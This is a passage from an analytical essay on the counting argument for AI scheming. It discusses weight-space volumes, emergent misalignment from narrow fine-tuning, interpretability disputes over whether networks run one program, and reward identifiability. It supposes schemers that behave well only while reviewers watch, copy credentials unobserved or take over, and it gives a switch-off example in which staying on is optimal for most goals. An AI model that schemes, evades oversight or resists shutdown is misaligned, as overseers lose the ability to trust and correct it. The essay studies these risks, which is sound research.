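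A larger region doesn't always mean a better model. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different fractions of a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits, then measured their regions using only a small part of the data. All the networks scored well on that part, but those trained on less data had much larger regions and did much worse on new images. Measuring on more data shrank nearly every region, but the regions of the worse networks shrank faster, until those of the better networks were relatively large. A schemer's region would shrink in this way only if the extra data included situations in which it misbehaves.

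### Why nobody can run the count for schemers

The sampling studies could easily sort their networks by their outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues read off 128 outputs for each network, and Mingard and colleagues read off 100. Counting schemers would require a test of whether a given weight setting makes the model a schemer.

No existing test reliably shows whether a model is a schemer. Watching a model in training or staging opportunities for it to misbehave cannot identify every schemer, and nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights.

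A test would also need models to sort into schemers and non-schemers. If the chance of drawing a small language model is 1 in 10^360,000,000, random draws will never produce an assistant capable of scheming. Researchers would instead have to train a known schemer and a known aligned model and estimate the volume of weight settings around each. The comparison would be reliable only if both models were typical of their kinds and the error in the estimates were much less than a few dozen bits.

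### Narrow and general misalignment

The closest thing to such a comparison involves bad behaviour that was not hidden. Developers often adapt a finished language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If the examples are harmful in one narrow area, the model sometimes becomes harmful in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy*, Ed Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) asked why fine-tuning doesn't teach only the narrow behaviour.

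A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't reliably prevent the general misalignment. The model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and with a smaller share it learned neither behaviour well.

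To get a model that was bad only at medicine, they had to add a penalty for departing from the original model's answers on other subjects. This produced models that gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. So the same medical examples have at least two solutions, a narrow one and a general one, and the researchers could compare them in three ways:

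- The general solution fitted the training examples better, and did so with a smaller change to the model.
- When they added random noise to the changes, the narrow solution's performance deteriorated faster.
- When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and went on training, it turned into a generally misaligned one.

Tolerance of noise is closely related to having more room in weight space, and a smaller change puts the solution closer to where fine-tuning started. A count over weights would try to measure both. But the general solution also scored better, whereas a counting argument compares models that score equally well. Someone discussing the results suggested that a narrow model needs a filter for medical questions, and that the scoring rule penalises it heavily whenever the filter misses one. If so, part of the general solution's advantage comes from its better score rather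 than from the number of weight settings that produce it.

Other results suggest that the advantage depends on the examples. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests for advice in the training data as programming tasks, or the other way round, without changing the content. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The fine-tuned model's answers also tended to be less harmful the further a question was from the training examples in the original model's internal representation. The "general" solution is therefore less general than its name implies. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar sensitivity. A few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but the effect was largely due to differences in response length.

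The comparison is better evidence about how strongly training disfavors an added condition than about scheming. A schemer that relies on a learned rule such as "behave well unless the reviewers are gone" resembles the narrow model with its filter, and this result suggests that training would tend not to produce it. A schemer that works out when to behave from a single long-term goal needs no such filter, and the experiment didn't include anything like it.

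### Gradient descent follows a path

Even knowing exactly how much of weight space each kind of model takes up would not be enough to predict which one training produces, because gradient descent doesn't pick weight settings at random. It moves downhill in small steps, so it won't reach a large region of good solutions if no downhill path leads there from the starting point.

Scherlis and Belrose show the difference with a valley that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Networks that start at random points and go downhill bunch together exponentially faster in the steep directions than in the shallow ones, so their final spread doesn't match what random drawing would give at the same loss. Adding the right kind of random noise to each step would correct this in principle, but only after unrealistically long training. They therefore think the strongest volume hypothesis, in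 which training amounts to random drawing, is "likely false" for real networks. They find a weaker version reasonable, in which the starting distribution determines how often training ends in each separate region but not where within it.

Once the penalty was removed, training moved the narrow medical model along a downhill path from the narrow solution to the general one. There is no overall slope between an aligned model and a schemer that earn exactly the same score, so which one training reaches could depend on which came first. Counting the weight settings at the end of training gives no information about that order.

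Developers begin an assistant's reinforcement learning with a network that has already learned to predict a huge amount of text, and its weights are very different from a typical random initialization. The relevant settings for that stage are those that training can reach from that network, so a solution that takes up little of the whole space could still be the most likely result.

One could count initial weight settings instead of final ones. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating what share of the starting distribution leads to a given behaviour after training, which would be almost exactly the probability that training produces it. Mingard and colleagues did this by training a million small networks. Nobody can afford to train a large language model a million times, and anyone who could would still have to identify which of the resulting models were schemers.

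## How the count changes between weights, programs, functions and goals

If we could measure what share of weight settings produces each kind of model, those shares would also determine the shares at the other levels, because a program or function's share is the total share of the weight settings that produce it. Counts of goals, programs and functions give different results because each assigns equal shares to the items at its own level instead of deriving them from the weight settings.

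### Carrying a size upward

A map between two levels sends every object at the lower level to exactly one object at the higher level. Running a network on every input, for example, sends its weight setting to one function. Given a measure μ on the lower level and a map f, the size of a class C at the higher level is

size of C = μ(all the lower-level objects that f sends into C).

In the sixteen-network example, the rule gives the honest function a size of 12 and each scheming function a size of 1. Mathematicians call the new measure the pushforward of μ.

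A function has the same size whether its weight settings are added up directly or grouped into programs first. So someone who measures weight settings and adds up their sizes at each level gets the same odds of a schemer throughout, as long as no program, function or goal is shared by schemers and aligned models. The odds change only if they ignore those sizes and count every program, function or goal at a given level equally.

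A count of goals doesn't determine the number of functions, programs or weight settings. For example, knowing that there are 512 scheming goals and one aligned goal doesn't tell us how many weight settings produce each goal. A prediction about training that starts from a list of goals also needs those numbers.

When models are strings of n bits, the free bits supply the numbers, as in the one-megabyte file: 2^(n − S) strings carry out a model that needs S particular bits. If N kinds of schemer need S bits each, and a single aligned solution needs A bits, schemers have more strings only if

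N × 2^(n − S) > 2^(n − A), which means log₂ N > S − A.

Each extra bit per schemer halves the advantage schemers get from having many possible goals, so a thousand goals offset about 10 extra bits and a million offset about 20. S includes the bits that specify the schemer's own goal, so the limit on how much a longer list of goals can add still applies.

### Models made of 30 bits

Take an invented training run whose models are strings of 30 bits, and suppose that it is equally likely to end at any string that scores well. Two kinds of string do:

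- Strings with a certain ten-bit opening contain a reasoning engine. The next ten bits are its goal slot, and the last ten are free. Of the 1,024 possible slot contents, 512 make the model a schemer and one is the trainers' goal. The other 511 score badly in training and drop out.
- Strings with a certain 16-bit opening contain a program that does what the trainers intended without a goal slot. The remaining 14 bits are free.

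| What gets equal shares | Schemers | Aligned | Odds of a schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 512 | 1 | 512 to 1 |
| Programs, ignoring free bits | 512 | 2 | 256 to 1 |
| Functions, if outputs record only "complies" or "takes over" | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Functions, if outputs also record what the model does afterwards | 512 | 1 | 512 to 1 |
| Strings | 524,288 | 17,408 | 30 to 1 |
| Strings, if each schemer needs six more bits | 8,192 | 17,408 | 1 to 2 |

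The two aligned programs behave identically, so they count as one function. The 512 schemers all take over on the same occasions, so they also count as one function unless the table includes what they do with their power.

Each schemer has 2^10 = 1,024 strings, and the schemers together have 524,288. The aligned model with a goal slot also has 1,024 strings, but the one without a slot has 2^14 = 16,384. Each aligned model counts once in the program count, although the one without a slot accounts for 94% of the aligned strings.

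The last row shows the case where a schemer needs six extra bits to work out when to act. That leaves it four free bits, or 16 strings, which makes the aligned models about twice as common as all the schemers together. The first four rows would stay the same, because a schemer's share in a count of goals, programs or functions doesn't depend on how many bits it needs.

Schemers are ahead by 1.9 to 1 with four extra bits and slightly behind with five. The inequality gives nearly the same threshold, five bits, because the 512 goals are worth nine bits and a schemer already needs four more bits than the aligned program without a slot.

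Adding goals changes much less. If the slot took up 20 bits, and half its contents still made a schemer, there would be 524,288 scheming goals for one aligned goal. The odds of a schemer from counting strings would rise only from 30 to 1 to 32 to 1, because the aligned program without a slot never names a goal from the list. Without that program, counting strings with the original slot would give 512 to 1, as counting goals does, and a longer list would raise the odds in proportion. Someone who relies on a count of goals is therefore assuming that no aligned program is shorter than one that names the right goal in a slot.

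### Whether a network has one program

In the invented run, each string has one program by definition. For a real network, only the step from weights to function is beyond dispute, because the weights and the input determine the score of each possible output. If the software then picks an output at random, the function's table can list the probabilities.

Hubinger's count also needs a fact about which program each network carries out, and Belrose denies that there is an objective one.

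Networks can learn different procedures for the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59, much as hours on a clock wrap around after 12. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points around a circle, but they used the circle in two ways. In the "Clock" procedure, a network adds the angles of the two points and reads the answer off the total. In the "Pizza" procedure, it takes the point halfway between them, inside the circle, and works out which slice that point is in.

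The Clock requires a network to multiply its inputs. The attention layer, which mixes information from different inputs, can do this. The Pizza needs little more than absolute values. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and networks with attention held constant tended to learn the Pizza. Some in between may have combined the two. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in a circle, so other procedures were also common.

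Whether these are several programs for one function depends on what the function's table records. Pizza and Clock networks have the same function if the table lists only final answers, but different functions if it lists scores. When two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, the halfway point is close to the centre, where the slices meet, and a Pizza network gives the right answer a lower score. Zhong and colleagues used this pattern to tell the procedures apart. In one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

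Even the number of procedures is open to argument. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. Remainders of 3 and 10, for example, identify the number 10. In their account, each neuron in the first layer responds to a group of neighbouring answers that includes the right one, and combining enough groups identifies it. They compare the two versions to implementations of a standard method for searching a network of points, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the points in a linked list or a queue.

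A harder question for Hubinger's count is whether each network has only one program. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves. Each circuit could be read as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 different ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations of the network in total, most of them incompatible with each other.

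In the same search on many networks, the median number of explanations of this kind rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to four gates. A language model is much larger than these networks and trained on far more tasks, so the two trends would push its number of explanations in opposite directions.

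Researchers can test a proposed program by matching its variables to parts of the network, changing one of those parts, and checking whether the output changes as the program predicts. This is a stricter test than whether an interpretation fits. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes this kind of matching as an account of what it takes for any system to carry out a computation.

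One of their examples is a circuit with four inputs. It checks whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two results match. In a second description, the circuit works out the final answer from all four inputs at once and copies it to the output. This description has no variable for whether the last two inputs match, but its other variables determine it. Each description translates exactly into the other, so choosing between them means deciding what to treat as a variable.

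The matching needs some limit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper also demonstrates this with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to finish sentences such as "When Ann and Tom met, Ann gave the keys to" with the right name. The random models couldn't do it, but with a flexible enough matching they scored 100% on the test for an algorithm that can. The problem doesn't arise if the matching is linear, so that it can only rescale and add the network's internal numbers. But there is evidence that networks store some information in other ways, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

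This supports Belrose's denial if an "objective" fact has to hold without any choice of matching, but there may still be facts that hold once somebody has chosen one. Sun and Toneva (2026) take this middle position in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They found that defining "algorithm" without a level of abstraction leads to absurd results about which algorithms are the same, so they fix a level first.

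Sun and Toneva then test whether two networks share a procedure without identifying it. They wrote six solutions for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks for each solution and compared the networks' internal representations on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks with the same solution scored high. Different sorting solutions averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting solutions. One could fairly say that the 600 networks run six programs, one for each solution, or two, one that sorts and one that counts.

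It is also uncertain where in a language model a procedure is carried out. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* that a model solves by getting first to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, he picked 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the activity they had when the model was given only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba. He tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each had this effect on their own.

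It is still unsettled whether such alternatives are different programs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different structures were interchangeable in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, which is a reason to treat them as one program. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its own circuits were interchangeable and found that they were not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is well defined.

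### What a count of schemers needs from programs

Much of this dispute doesn't affect a count of weight settings. If one observer treats the Clock and the Pizza as two programs and another treats them as one, the second observer's program covers as many weight settings as the first observer's two combined, so the total for all such networks is the same. The number of programs matters only if each program counts equally.

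However, a description can be too coarse. In the 30-bit run, an observer might treat the engine as a single program and the contents of its slot as data. That program would cover 512 kinds of schemer and one aligned model, and its size would not indicate the odds of getting a schemer rather than the aligned model.

A single network can also be a schemer on one reading and not on another. A model that copies credentials whenever no reviewer is present might be carrying out a plan or following a bad habit. If both readings pass every test, the weights no longer determine whether it counts as a schemer, and the count can only be a range. If this were true of half the scheming strings in the 30-bit run, there would be between 262,144 and 524,288 schemers, and the odds against the aligned models would be between 15 and 30 to 1. No reading can make a model that takes over into an aligned one, because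 the weights fix what it does. The ambiguity would change the verdict only if many networks were ambiguous or the count were very close.

Nobody has measured how often this happens. The 45,543 explanations of the XOR network differ in which logic gates they attribute to it, and a large model might have as many explanations that all imply it isn't scheming.

A model's behaviour in training can't settle the matter either. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks to read a sequence of zeros and ones and say whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in 19 and four in one. They also built two small networks with different structures whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities when the experimenter reads them. No number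 of input-output trials can distinguish the two, but recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. An internal test for scheming would likewise have to find a difference that training behaviour doesn't show, and researchers would need to know which difference to look for.

In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Belrose told Hubinger that the mathematical theory of very wide networks already provides a realistic measure over networks. Hubinger liked the idea, but said that connecting such low-level properties to high-level ones like deception gets "quite tricky". Belrose replied that he should make the argument, since she had not seen it anywhere.

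### One behaviour, many goals

We can move from counting functions to counting goals only if each function has one goal. Reinforcement-learning theory makes this condition precise. A goal is represented as a reward function, which gives a number to each situation. The agent's function is its policy, which lists the action it takes in each situation. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward in the long run, with each reward multiplied by a discount γ below 1 for every step of delay.

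Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Number the actions so that the policy always takes action 1. Let P₁ be the table of chances that action 1 leads from each situation to each other one, let Pₐ be the same table for another action a, and let R be the list of rewards. The policy is optimal exactly when

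(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each situation to an agent that follows the policy. The condition therefore says that no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next situation.

A reward function that is zero everywhere always meets this condition, because every policy then earns the same reward. If two reward functions meet it, so do their sum and every positive multiple of either. A policy that fits one reward function with any nonzero entry therefore fits infinitely many. Ng and Russell had to add their own preferences to choose among them, such as favoring reward functions under which an agent loses a lot of reward by departing from the policy.

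Some of these reward functions differ only in how they are written. Choose any number Φ(s) for each situation s, within some fixed limits, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward. Over the agent's whole future the additions come to

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. The old and new rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order in every environment. Ng, Harada and Russell described this in 1999.

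Other reward functions lead to the same behaviour only in one environment. Suppose one agent gets 10 when a coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails, and another gets 5 either way. With a fair coin, both value the toss at 5, so both will accept an offer of 6 to skip it. If the coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, the first agent will turn down the 6 and toss, while the second will still skip.

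*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of evidence unchanged. Even unlimited evidence often fits several reward functions. Perfect behaviour narrows them down less than the behaviour of an agent that makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, because how often such an agent makes each mistake shows how much that mistake reduces its reward.

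These results don't refute Belrose and Pope's claim that a goal can't change without some possible change in behaviour. Belrose and Pope can treat all reward functions that rank policies alike in every environment as one goal. The two coin-tossing agents have different goals, but a table that covers both coins has different entries for the two agents.

The results assume that the agent is optimal or makes mistakes in a known way. Real models aren't optimal, and their mistakes don't follow a known pattern. Clumsy pursuit of one goal can look the same as skilful pursuit of another, so even a complete table of an agent's behaviour identifies a single goal only given an assumption about the agent's competence. Belrose's reading of the counting argument groups functions by the goals they correspond to, so it needs such an assumption. It also needs a rule for networks that are mixtures of habits,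 which no single goal describes well.

If a network has a goal slot, its weights determine its goal by setting the contents of the slot. Schemers with different goals can share a function, so for such networks we can't map weights to functions and then functions to goals.

The step from goals to behaviour is safer, because an optimal agent's goal and environment determine what it does, apart from ties. A measure on goals therefore gives a measure on behaviours. Suppose an assistant can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among 99 others. If each of the 100 outcomes gets a random reward from the same distribution, the highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of them, so staying on is best for 99% of reward functions.

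The switch-off example is a simple form of the argument for "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals give an agent reasons to seek the same things, such as survival and resources. In the same discussion, Hubinger was asked whether that argument was unsound too, since it also relies on counting. He replied that a valid version is possible but has to count algorithms, not functions. In the switch-off example, the step from goals to behaviour is sound, but the 99% depends on how the outcomes are listed. If the 99 outcomes are treated as one, "still running", with a single random reward, the figure falls to 50%.
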